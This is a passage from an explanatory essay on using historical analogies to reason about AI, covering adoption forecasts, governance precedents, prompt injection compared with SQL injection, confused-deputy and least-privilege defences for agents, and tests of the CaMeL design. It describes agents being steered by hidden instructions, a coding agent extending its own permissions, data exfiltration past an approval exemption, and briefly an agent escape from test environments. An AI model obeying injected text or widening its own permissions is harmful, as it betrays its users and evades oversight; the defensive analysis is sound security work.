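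*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, which it describes as moving from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies", and from there to "AI is normal technology". The first step doesn't follow, because something unprecedented could also have gradual effects at first. The post accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but for the opposite reason, because AI is so abnormal that Western countries can't safely slow their defences while their adversaries speed up.

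The comparison with electricity supports the economic forecast much better than it supports the preference for resilience. Productivity figures are averages over a whole economy, but a single early user can do serious harm. Hospitals waiting ten years to adopt a model does not delay a criminal who uses it on the day of its release. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 began in a test environment, which also counts against the claim that risks arise only at deployment.

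Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In their guide, they describe the economic and safety arguments as largely separate and acknowledge that a reader could accept one without the other. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it, by placing limits outside the system. That claim has to be tested on AI systems, and the history of factory motors has no bearing on it.

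### How far AI has spread

By late 2026 the evidence on adoption mostly fitted the slow view. In a talk, Narayanan cited an early estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* (2026) cites a global workforce survey by PricewaterhouseCoopers in which 14 per cent used generative AI daily and 6 per cent used agents. Mint's *Here's how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* (2026) found AI in use throughout large companies but no clear rise in productivity across the economy, although three-quarters of 801 executives in one survey reported positive returns.

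Software is the main exception. Many engineers now describe what they want in plain English and let AI write the code. This fits the history of factory motors quite well, because a programmer can run generated code immediately on equipment the company already owns, and tests catch many of the errors. A hospital, by contrast, has to change its procedures, training and insurance first.

Medicine also shows how easily people can treat one example as representative of a whole class. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55 per cent. Hinton was clearly wrong about the timing. But the Mayo Clinic is one famous hospital, and it might have hired even more radiologists without AI.

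The lack of a rise in productivity is weaker evidence than it looks. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, and four years later the effect of electricity would not have shown in the productivity figures either. Even someone who expects AI to transform the economy suddenly in the 2030s would expect little change by 2026. The figures are evidence against predictions of an upheaval within the first four years, but they don't help decide between the other views.

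Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction that is easier to check. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. But Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals still scored slightly higher than the ten best AI forecasters combined as a team. The gap was 0.26 points per question, far too small to rule out luck, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

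The prediction has held, but only narrowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that skilled human teams are already nearly as accurate as the available information allows. If they are right, AI forecasters should level off near their current accuracy. A clear AI lead over the next year or two would be evidence against the wider view that there are few mental tasks at which AI can far outperform people.

### Four technologies in a RAND report

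Comparing AI with several past technologies gives some protection against relying on a single striking comparison, but someone still has to choose which technologies to include. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He says he chose these four because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways, and because they differ enough to teach different lessons. This is a sensible way to examine a debate, but it doesn't produce a fair sample of past technologies. It leaves out medicines and aircraft, for example, which governments have regulated for generations.

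The first four rows below follow Vermeer's own comparison, and the last summarises his account of what happened:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to security or safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
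| Outcome of governance | Mostly successful | Mostly successful | Failed after early success | Succeeded in 1975, failed in 2018 |

Encryption is the "cautionary tale". In the 1970s academics invented public key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried to stop government funding for such research, then tried to use arms export rules to limit its spread. In 1979 the NSA began talking to universities, and they agreed on a limited security review. That agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need strong encryption, and the government dropped most of the controls within a few years of a critical 1996 report by the National Academies. The controls had not stopped determined people from getting strong encryption, and the weak "export-grade"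 versions that software makers had built in left security holes for decades.

Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any AI rule that depends heavily on controlling things like software or model weights. That conclusion rests mostly on encryption, the only one of the four technologies that Vermeer lists as having nothing physical to control, and the only one for which the government's main policy clearly failed. Without encryption, he could not have compared technologies that had something physical to control with one that did not, and the report would have read as a fairly encouraging account of governments and scientists managing new technologies.

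Each of the other cases is also the main or only support for a lesson. The internet is Vermeer's only example of a government handing control to private engineers and getting good results. Nuclear technology provides most of his support for an international agency of the kind he considers for very dangerous AI. Genetic engineering is his only example of a voluntary pause. In the early 1970s biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming.

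How a case is defined matters as much as which cases are chosen. Vermeer treats Asilomar as a success and notes that the Soviet delegates joined the consensus. He deliberately sets biological weapons aside as a separate subject. But the Soviet Union had recently set up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that went on to use genetic engineering in weapons research. A historian who treated all of genetic engineering as one case would have to count that research as a grave failure.

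Laplace's formula gives a rough idea of how much these choices matter, though Vermeer makes no such calculation and the results are not real probabilities. If nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering (Asilomar) count as successes and encryption as a failure, the formula gives a 67 per cent chance of success next time. Leaving out encryption raises this to 80 per cent. Keeping encryption and adding the gene-edited babies that a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 as a separate failure gives 57 per cent. With only the original four cases, the chance is 50 per cent if the Soviet programme makes genetic engineering count as a failure.

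An author can check this in a few minutes by removing each case in turn and asking whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the argument depends on that case, and the author should defend it in detail. Vermeer's warning about encryption can be defended this way, because he explains why the controls failed, and it is easy to see why a file of model weights would be just as hard to contain.

### Structured analogies

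Two forecasting researchers designed a procedure that makes it harder for one person to choose the cases and draw the conclusion. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, divide the work like this:

1. Experts list as many similar past cases as they can.
2. They rate how similar each case is to the one they want to forecast.
3. They match the outcome of each past case to one of the possible outcomes of the present one.
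4. An administrator, who has not chosen the cases, derives a forecast from the answers.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, which were either obscure or disguised so that people would not recognise them. They included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover, a protest by artists who wanted public money, and a dispute in which nations prepared for war. For each conflict, participants chose from a list of three to six possible decisions. Guessing would have been right about 28 per cent of the time. Experts who used only their own judgement were right in 32 per cent of 106 forecasts, hardly better than students, who were right in 29 per cent of 169. With structured analogies, experts were right 46 per cent of the time. Those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 per cent of the time.

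The improvement is large, but the evidence for it is thin. In another account of the same research, 41 experts working alone with the method made only 60 forecasts, and 45 per cent were right. With so few forecasts, luck could easily move that figure by a dozen percentage points in either direction. There were also only eight conflicts, and they varied enormously. Green and Armstrong found that unaided experts were right 73 per cent of the time about the nurses and never about the takeover.

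The 60 per cent figure may overstate how much the analogies helped. Experts may find it easier to think of analogies for common disputes such as strikes, and those disputes may be easier to forecast by any method.

Green and Armstrong also told some students to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how many would end in each way. These students were right 33 per cent of the time, as often as students who simply picked the most likely decision. Thinking about similar situations in the abstract didn't help, so any benefit from analogies probably comes from recalling real cases. But role-playing was more accurate than the experts' analogies. When students acted out the conflicts in assigned roles, the outcome matched the real decision 62 per cent of the time.

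Later tests found smaller gains. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government programmes in a European country. One subsidised laptops for students and the other trained parents in internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgement. Another twenty used analogies, and their forecasts were on average 8.4 per cent more accurate than unaided judgement. Ten used the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their forecasts. This improved accuracy by 27 per cent. Discussing analogies as a group over dinner improved it by 54.4 per cent, but that result comes from a single group of five people.

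Nikolopoulos and colleagues simplified the procedure by letting the experts make the final forecast themselves, so their study did not test the effect of having one person pick the cases and another draw the conclusion. Each expert also recalled only about one analogy on average. In a more recent comparison, 69 people with some expertise forecast whether very large projects would meet their objectives. Forecasts made using analogies were again more accurate than unaided judgement, and sharing the analogies in groups improved accuracy further.

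None of these studies forecast the effects of a new technology, and there are good reasons to expect worse results for such forecasts. Thousands of strikes have ended, but only a handful of technologies have changed the whole economy, and their effects unfolded over decades and overlapped. An industrial relations specialist may have seen several strikes, whereas nobody alive remembers the electrification of factories. The conflicts also had only a few possible endings, while people disagree about what the possible endings are with AI.

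The procedure is still worth borrowing because it records how people chose the cases. A team that wants to know how its customers will treat a new safety rule can first write down the possible outcomes, then ask several people to list past cases independently. They should rate how similar each case is in the features that produced its outcome, since a general impression of similarity may only reflect which stories are famous. Someone else can then calculate the forecast and recalculate it with each case left out in turn.

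### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters also face the reference class problem when they extend AI's own record, because they have to decide how far back to look. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

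| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
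| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were more optimistic than most forecasters', but still far too low. He compares the researchers' December 2024 forecast about mathematics with an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution came in September 2026, and nobody had formally validated it when he wrote. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

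"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at forecasts made one year ahead, and the median forecast was close to the actual score on most tests. For FrontierMath, the median was 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The median was far off only for Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where it was 62 per cent and AI scored 82 per cent. But most of the forecasts Todd examined looked further ahead than a year, and an error in the assumed rate of progress grows with time.

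Reliance on past rates explains part of the error. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast halfway between the two. This was a reasonable hedge between two reference classes, but progress stayed on the faster trend, so he had given too much weight to the older record. Extending the recent trend would also have relied on a past rate, and would have been more accurate.

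Todd gives a second reason that has little to do with the choice of class. Low scores tend to rise by multiplication, so a move from 2 to 4 per cent is about as much progress as one from 10 to 20 per cent. He had treated the move from 2 to 4 more like one from 10 to 12. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts improved.

The forecasts about mathematics probably missed for a different reason. Todd thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and he gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The surveyed researchers may have thought the same, or they may have looked at how slowly people solve these problems. Mathematicians had settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in the 24 years before the survey. A forecaster who expected the next one to take about as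 long would have predicted the late 2040s, not far from the researchers' median. That estimate would have been reasonable for human mathematicians but was far too late for AI.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a different record. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* likewise says that people who predicted rapid improvement were correct, but that the disruption many of them expected has not appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021 he predicted the next five years of AI technology with uncanny accuracy but got its social effects mostly wrong.

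Revenue is hard to classify. It measures how much people pay to use AI, and it grew faster than the superforecasters expected, so at least one form of adoption has been quick.

The right reference class therefore depends on which outcome matters to the decision. A company that wants to know how soon hospitals will rely on its model can learn something from the history of electricity. If it wants to know how long a limit on its AI agents will remain adequate, it should start from the recent trend in what agents can do and plan for the possibility that progress will be faster than that trend.

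## Testing whether the same cause is at work in computer security and in AI agents

A well-chosen past case supports a lesson about AI only if the cause that operated then also operates now. Computer security is a good field in which to check this, because engineers usually know exactly why an old attack worked and why the remedy stopped it. Hesse's distinction between likeness and causation applies to the remedy as well as to the failure, so the test has three steps:

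1. Name the mechanism behind the old failure.
2. Name what made the old remedy work.
3. Look for both in the AI system.

An AI system may share the cause of a past security failure but lack the conditions that made the remedy work. The past case is then good evidence that the AI system could fail in the same way, but weak evidence that the same remedy would help.

### Why parameterised queries stop SQL injection

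Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. The programmer writes most of each command in advance, and the website fills in whatever a visitor types into a form. Suppose a librarian searches for a member called Jones. The library's website builds this command:

`SELECT * FROM members WHERE surname = 'Jones'`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. But if the librarian types O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name after the O, and the database reads "Brien" as part of the command. This makes the command invalid, so the database returns an error.

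In SQL injection, a hostile visitor types text that the database will run as a command. This is possible because the website joins the programmer's command and the visitor's text into a single string, and the database has to separate them afterwards. The library's error has the same cause, although nobody has attacked the library.

In a parameterised query, the programmer puts a placeholder where the name will go:

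`SELECT * FROM members WHERE surname = ?`

The website sends the name separately, to take the place of the question mark. The database treats it as a surname to look up, even if it contains apostrophes or whole commands, so the librarian can find O'Brien and a hostile visitor's command returns no results.

This remedy works because SQL has a strict grammar, which lets the programmer finalize the command before the visitor's text arrives. The library also loses no functionality, because a surname never needs to act as a command.

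### Why language models have no equivalent

Willison (2022) named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers were building products by pasting a user's text after their own instructions and sending both to a language model. Riley Goodside had just shown that the pasted text could make the model drop a translation task and do something else. Willison thought SQL injection was the obvious parallel, and he hoped for a similar fix that would let developers send instructions and data separately.

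One version of GPT-3 already accepted instructions and data separately, but text in the data slot could still override the instructions. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that making this separation work looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a fuller objection in December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, argues that the comparison is dangerous. He gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a language model to check whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate could hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model might follow that instruction.

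A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. The recruiter's question and the candidate's CV are both part of that text, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions from the right source, and they can also mark the data as data or scan it for attacks. David C thinks these measures help, but they add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one built in, so prompt injection may never have a complete remedy.

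| | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the failure? | A program joins a trusted command to a stranger's text | A program joins trusted instructions to a stranger's text |
| What separates instructions from data? | A fixed grammar | Tendencies the model learned in training |
| Can a developer fix the command before the text arrives? | Yes | Not inside the model |
| Does the text ever need to change the task? | No | Often |

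*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains the further difference in the last row. An agent that reads the manual for a new tool follows instructions it found in its data, as its user wants. An agent summarising a report of a software fault may find that the fault depends on another, and sensibly summarise both. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would prevent both behaviours.

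Such a barrier would not stop all manipulation either. A model has to use its data to answer, so the data will influence the answer even if the model obeys no instructions in it. For example, a candidate can exaggerate on a CV without hiding any instructions in it.

David C says that many web security specialists misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it resembles SQL injection. His only evidence is his own experience, though Willison's early hope is a documented example of the effect the comparison can have.

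He also draws a lesson from the history of SQL injection. People first described the attack in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. He fears that companies are now putting language models into most of their software in the same way. This lesson requires only that companies adopt a technology before their developers understand its weakness, which is plausible for AI agents. It can hold even if the two attacks have different remedies.

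David C's further claim that SQL injection is now rare in websites seems too optimistic. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, although it is not among the top ten in MITRE's separate analysis (2025) of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Programmers evidently still write vulnerable code even though a complete remedy has long been available.

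### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The phrase comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident roughly eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive some of its output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had no permission to change the billing file named it as the output file, and the compiler, which did have permission, wrote over the records.

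Hardy calls this "a nearly true story", and he worked for a company that sold the remedy he recommends. But the argument holds even if he changed some details, because a programmer can check whether such a system would fail.

The compiler treated the file name as a file name, as its programmer intended, and didn't mistake data for an instruction. It went wrong because it had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Customers would have to give the compiler a token for their output file, and no customer would have one for the billing file.

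An AI agent that manages someone's email has the same problem. It has its owner's authority to read and send messages, including messages from strangers. Capabilities solve only part of this problem. An agent can't misuse a token that nobody gave it, but it can still misuse the ones it has. A compiler uses the customer's token for the customer's output because a programmer wrote it that way, whereas an agent chooses how to use its tokens, and a stranger's message can influence that choice. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

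The choice of analogy affects the design. A designer who thinks of the recruitment system as a badly written database query will try to find and remove hidden instructions in CVs. David C is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A designer who instead thinks of the system as a confusable deputy will ask what a candidate could do with its tools, and remove any that the job doesn't need. The model could then score a CV but not invite anyone to an interview, send email or open another candidate's file.

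He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, job candidates cannot invite themselves to an interview, so a model that has just read a candidate's CV should not be able to invite that candidate either.

This rule protects the recruiter's tools but not the score, which a hidden line in the CV could still raise. A recruiter who relies on the score would still have to read the shortlisted CVs. David C accepts that some risk will always remain, and says that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate that risk.

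The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar limit. An agent is most at risk of leaking secrets when it can read private data, take in content from strangers and communicate with the outside world. Designers can remove any one of these abilities, but an email agent would be much less useful without it, so the Forum suggests partial limits, such as allowing the agent to write only to approved recipients.

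### Three principles from 1975

The idea of limiting what a program can do is much older than AI agents. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for computers that many people shared. Three of them apply directly to agents:

| Principle | What it requires | Example for an email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Every program and user has only the privileges the job requires | An agent that sorts messages cannot delete them |
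| Complete mediation | The system checks every access to every object | The mail server checks each message the agent sends, and does not rely on an earlier approval |
| Fail-safe defaults | The system refuses access unless a rule permits it | The agent can write only to people on a list |

Saltzer and Schroeder explain fail-safe defaults by comparing how mistakes are discovered. If a system denies access by default and an administrator forgets to grant a permission, someone will soon complain, but if it allows access by default, a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

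These principles pass the mechanism test better than parameterised queries do. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed them because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so an accident or an attacker could turn a program's full authority against its owner. Nobody knows how to build a flawless language model either. The remedy is a check outside the program, which limits the damage even if nobody has found the flaw and doesn't require the model to separate instructions from data.

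However, the remedy works only if designers know what the program's job requires and each request reaches the check in a form it can evaluate. Christodorescu and colleagues show that agents often fail to meet either condition.

A conventional program does much the same job every day, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's job changes with each request. If a user asks an agent to comment on a fault report, it needs permission to open that report and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, it no longer needs permission to write. Somebody has to turn each request into a set of permissions, and by the second request the agent may already have read text written by a stranger.

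The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open research problem. Granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them afterwards would be safer, but is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day.

Complete mediation is hard when an agent works a computer by clicking and typing. A click at a given point on the screen could save a draft or delete an account, so a rule about clicks doesn't help. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages a browser sends to websites, which are visibly different for the two actions. This works for browsers but not for every program on a computer.

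Another language model could do the checking, since it can interpret vague requests. But a check that is right 99 per cent of the time is much more useful against random mistakes than against an attacker, who can keep trying until the check fails.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which shares several authors with that paper, concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component. It accepts that better training can greatly reduce successful attacks, but argues that nobody should rely on training alone. Ordinary software should check each action against a written policy, and the agent should not be able to change the software or the policy.

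The paper also recommends information flow control, which labels data by its source and restricts where it can go. A system might let an agent read a password but block it from sending anything containing the password to an unknown website. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so a cautious system has to put the labels of all the inputs on every output. Before long, everything carries every label and the agent can send almost nothing.

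Neither paper includes fail-safe defaults among the five principles it compares attacks against, though both recommend denying access by default to files that contain secrets.

The principles have not all lasted equally well, which matters to anyone who cites them as proven. Smith (2012) found that least privilege and fail-safe defaults were still widely used in ordinary computing, but complete mediation was not. Firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs now share the decisions about what to allow, because no single one has enough information to make them all. Smith's findings are rough, since he relied partly on his own judgement and a review of twelve textbooks. Still, an agent designer who depends on complete mediation is attempting something most network designers have given up on.

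Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings". One of their eight principles is to minimise any mechanism that several users share, because information can pass through it. During the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents in separate test environments communicated through a software service they all used.

### Eleven attacks examined after the fact

As evidence that the principles matter, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews eleven attacks on real AI products, including ones from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. It marks which of five principles each product violated. The written descriptions of two attacks mention principles that the paper's summary table leaves out, so the totals depend on which a reader counts:

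| Principle violated | Attacks in the summary table | Attacks if the descriptions count too |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Protection of the security system itself from tampering | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | 2 |

Some of the cases are persuasive. A coding agent called Amp could edit the settings file that listed which commands it was allowed to run without asking, so hostile text could make it extend its own permissions. If Amp had been unable to edit that file, this attack would have failed, whatever the agent had read.

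Requiring an AI agent to ask permission by default is a sensible precaution, but it can fail if the exceptions are badly chosen. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had to ask a person before it ran many of the commands that could send data to unknown places. But its designers had exempted a common network command that could also send data off the machine.

The totals are much weaker evidence than these cases. The researchers knew how each attack had worked before they decided which principles it violated, and it is easy to find a violation of a broad principle in any failure. They counted secure information flow as violated in all eleven attacks, partly because most were attempts to steal data. Because this principle fits every case, it cannot help anyone predict which agents attackers will compromise.

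There is also no comparison with agents that resisted attack. Christodorescu and colleagues say that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. If so, nearly every agent violates least privilege, including those nobody has compromised, so finding a violation after an attack is weak evidence that it was the cause. The table also lists a violation in only six of the eleven, which is odd if nearly every agent has one.

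The cases are not independent either. Ten come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who also co-wrote Christodorescu and colleagues' paper. David C thanks him for discussions, and Willison passed on his argument about the normalization of deviance. His demonstrations are probably accurate, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT in response to the problem behind one of them. But he chose what to attack and what to publish, so his blog is not a fair sample of the ways agents fail.

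The review can therefore show that old kinds of mistake occur in new products, and it suggests specific repairs. It cannot show what share of attacks the principles would prevent, because nobody rebuilt the products to follow them and then attacked them again. A fairer review would define its terms first, have two people label each case separately, and include agents that withstood attack. Directly testing a system built on the principles would be even better.

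### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built such a system in 2025 and called it CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give a clear account of its design. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL divides the work like this:

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program that will find the notes, have them summarised and send the summary to the colleague.
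2. A "quarantined" language model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so a hidden instruction in the notes cannot make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the operator's policies before each action. One policy might forbid the agent to send private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

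The quarantined model applies least privilege, and the checks before each action apply complete mediation. The design also shares the property that made parameterised queries work, because the privileged model fixes the program before any untrusted text arrives. David C is right that a language model cannot enforce this separation internally, but developers can enforce it in the system around the model. He cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on this approach.

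Fixing the program in advance does not guarantee that the data is trustworthy. The notes could still cause the quarantined model to write a false summary. If the program looks up the colleague's address in a document, anyone who can edit that document could change the address. The policies are meant to catch cases like this, but someone has to write them correctly.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL originally stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, with comparable performance on the tasks. Later tests have mostly confirmed the security but found a greater loss of performance. Three of these tests appear in papers that present rival systems, *AgentSys* (2026), *Environment Steering* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). Two others come from groups that include one of CaMeL's authors. Peters-Gill and colleagues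 tested it on teams of agents, and Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted it for agents that operate a computer through its screen in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026).

| Test | Security with CaMeL | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* | No attacks succeeded | Completed 30% of tasks when nobody was attacking, and used over seven times as much text as an undefended agent |
| *Environment Steering* | Few attacks succeeded | Low task completion, while the rival system completed 61% |
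| *The LLMbda Calculus* | With policies on, no attacks succeeded; with them off, 138 of 141 did in one category with one model | Task completion collapsed with policies on |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.2% of attacks succeeded, against 12.9% without CaMeL | Modest for the strongest models, in a version adapted for teams |
| Foerster and colleagues | Hostile text could not add new actions to the plan | Kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models |

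The papers agree that the design stops most attacks and reduces the number of tasks the assistant completes, but they disagree widely about the size of that reduction. Researchers who present a rival system have little incentive to make CaMeL perform well, while its developers want it to. The tests also used different tasks, models and policies. The disagreement matters because an assistant that completes only three tasks in ten is of little use, even if it is secure.

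Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the disadvantage tended to shrink as models became more capable. This makes sense because the privileged model has to plan the whole task without seeing any of the data, and a better model can anticipate more of what might happen. If the trend continues, the disadvantage will matter less for tasks that a model can plan in advance.

Tasks on a screen are harder to plan. Foerster and colleagues' programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo, because the planner had to allow for pop-ups, failed clicks and pages it had never seen. A misleading image could still send the agent down the wrong branch of its own plan. CaMeL's policies don't help much here, for the same reason that a rule about clicks is useless.

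A different gap appears when agents work in teams. Even if every agent follows CaMeL's rules, one can pass a stranger's text to another as part of a request, and the receiving agent then treats that text as coming from a trusted user. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, and no attacks succeeded after that. Complete mediation therefore has to cover the messages between agents as well as each agent's actions.

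An agent cannot plan some tasks in advance. In one of the tests in *The LLMbda Calculus*, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file said, and two attacks succeeded. Such a request lets whoever wrote the file decide what the agent does, so the operator's main protection is to decide beforehand which tools the agent will have when it opens the file.

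## Finding evidence that does not depend on the analogy

The tests of CaMeL are independent evidence because their results would count just as much if nobody had compared AI agents with databases. Designers need such evidence because an argument from analogy can be right in one case and wrong in another.

*RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* describes two cases from astronomy. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated its position. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and astronomers again inferred an unknown planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it. The discovery of Neptune had made Vulcan look likely, and nobody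 could have found the mistake by studying Neptune more closely.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes's rule, which helps researchers compare explanations of the past in process tracing, works equally well for claims about AI. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

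Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, so it should not change anyone's mind. The ratio also depends on which alternative the hypothesis is compared with. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's, as Copernicus's system implied. This was strong evidence against Ptolemy's system, in which everything circles the Earth. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, implied the same phases, so the ratio between Copernicus's system and Brahe's was 1.

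This example uses invented numbers to compare analogies and tests as evidence. A company wonders whether requiring a second person to approve every deletion would prevent most of its AI agent's serious mistakes. It starts with even odds. Banks have long required two signatures on large payments, and the company gives this analogy a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

| Step | Ratio | Odds | Belief that the rule would work |
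|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two signatures at banks | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Mistake: adding double checks in pharmacies as new evidence | 1.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| From 60%, a trial on the agent succeeds | 6 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| From 60%, the trial fails | 1/6 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The third row is wrong because the bank and pharmacy checks work for the same reason, which is that a second person notices slips the first person missed. The company's main doubt is whether a second person would still notice them when an agent proposes hundreds of deletions a day. If the bank analogy fails on this point, the pharmacy analogy does too. The pharmacy only slightly strengthens the company's existing belief that double checks work among people, so its ratio is close to 1.

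The trial should have a larger ratio because it tests the doubtful step. If it would succeed six times out of seven when the rule works and one time out of seven when it doesn't, the ratio is 6 for a success and 1/6 for a failure. The company should estimate both chances before the trial starts. If the trial is so easy that the rule would pass either way, a success is not evidence that the rule works.

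Before the trial, the chance of success is 4 in 7, and the team's confidence after each possible result, weighted by the chance of that result, averages exactly 60 per cent. A team that expects to become more confident whatever happens has therefore made a mistake, usually by planning to explain away a failure.

### What each kind of evidence can show

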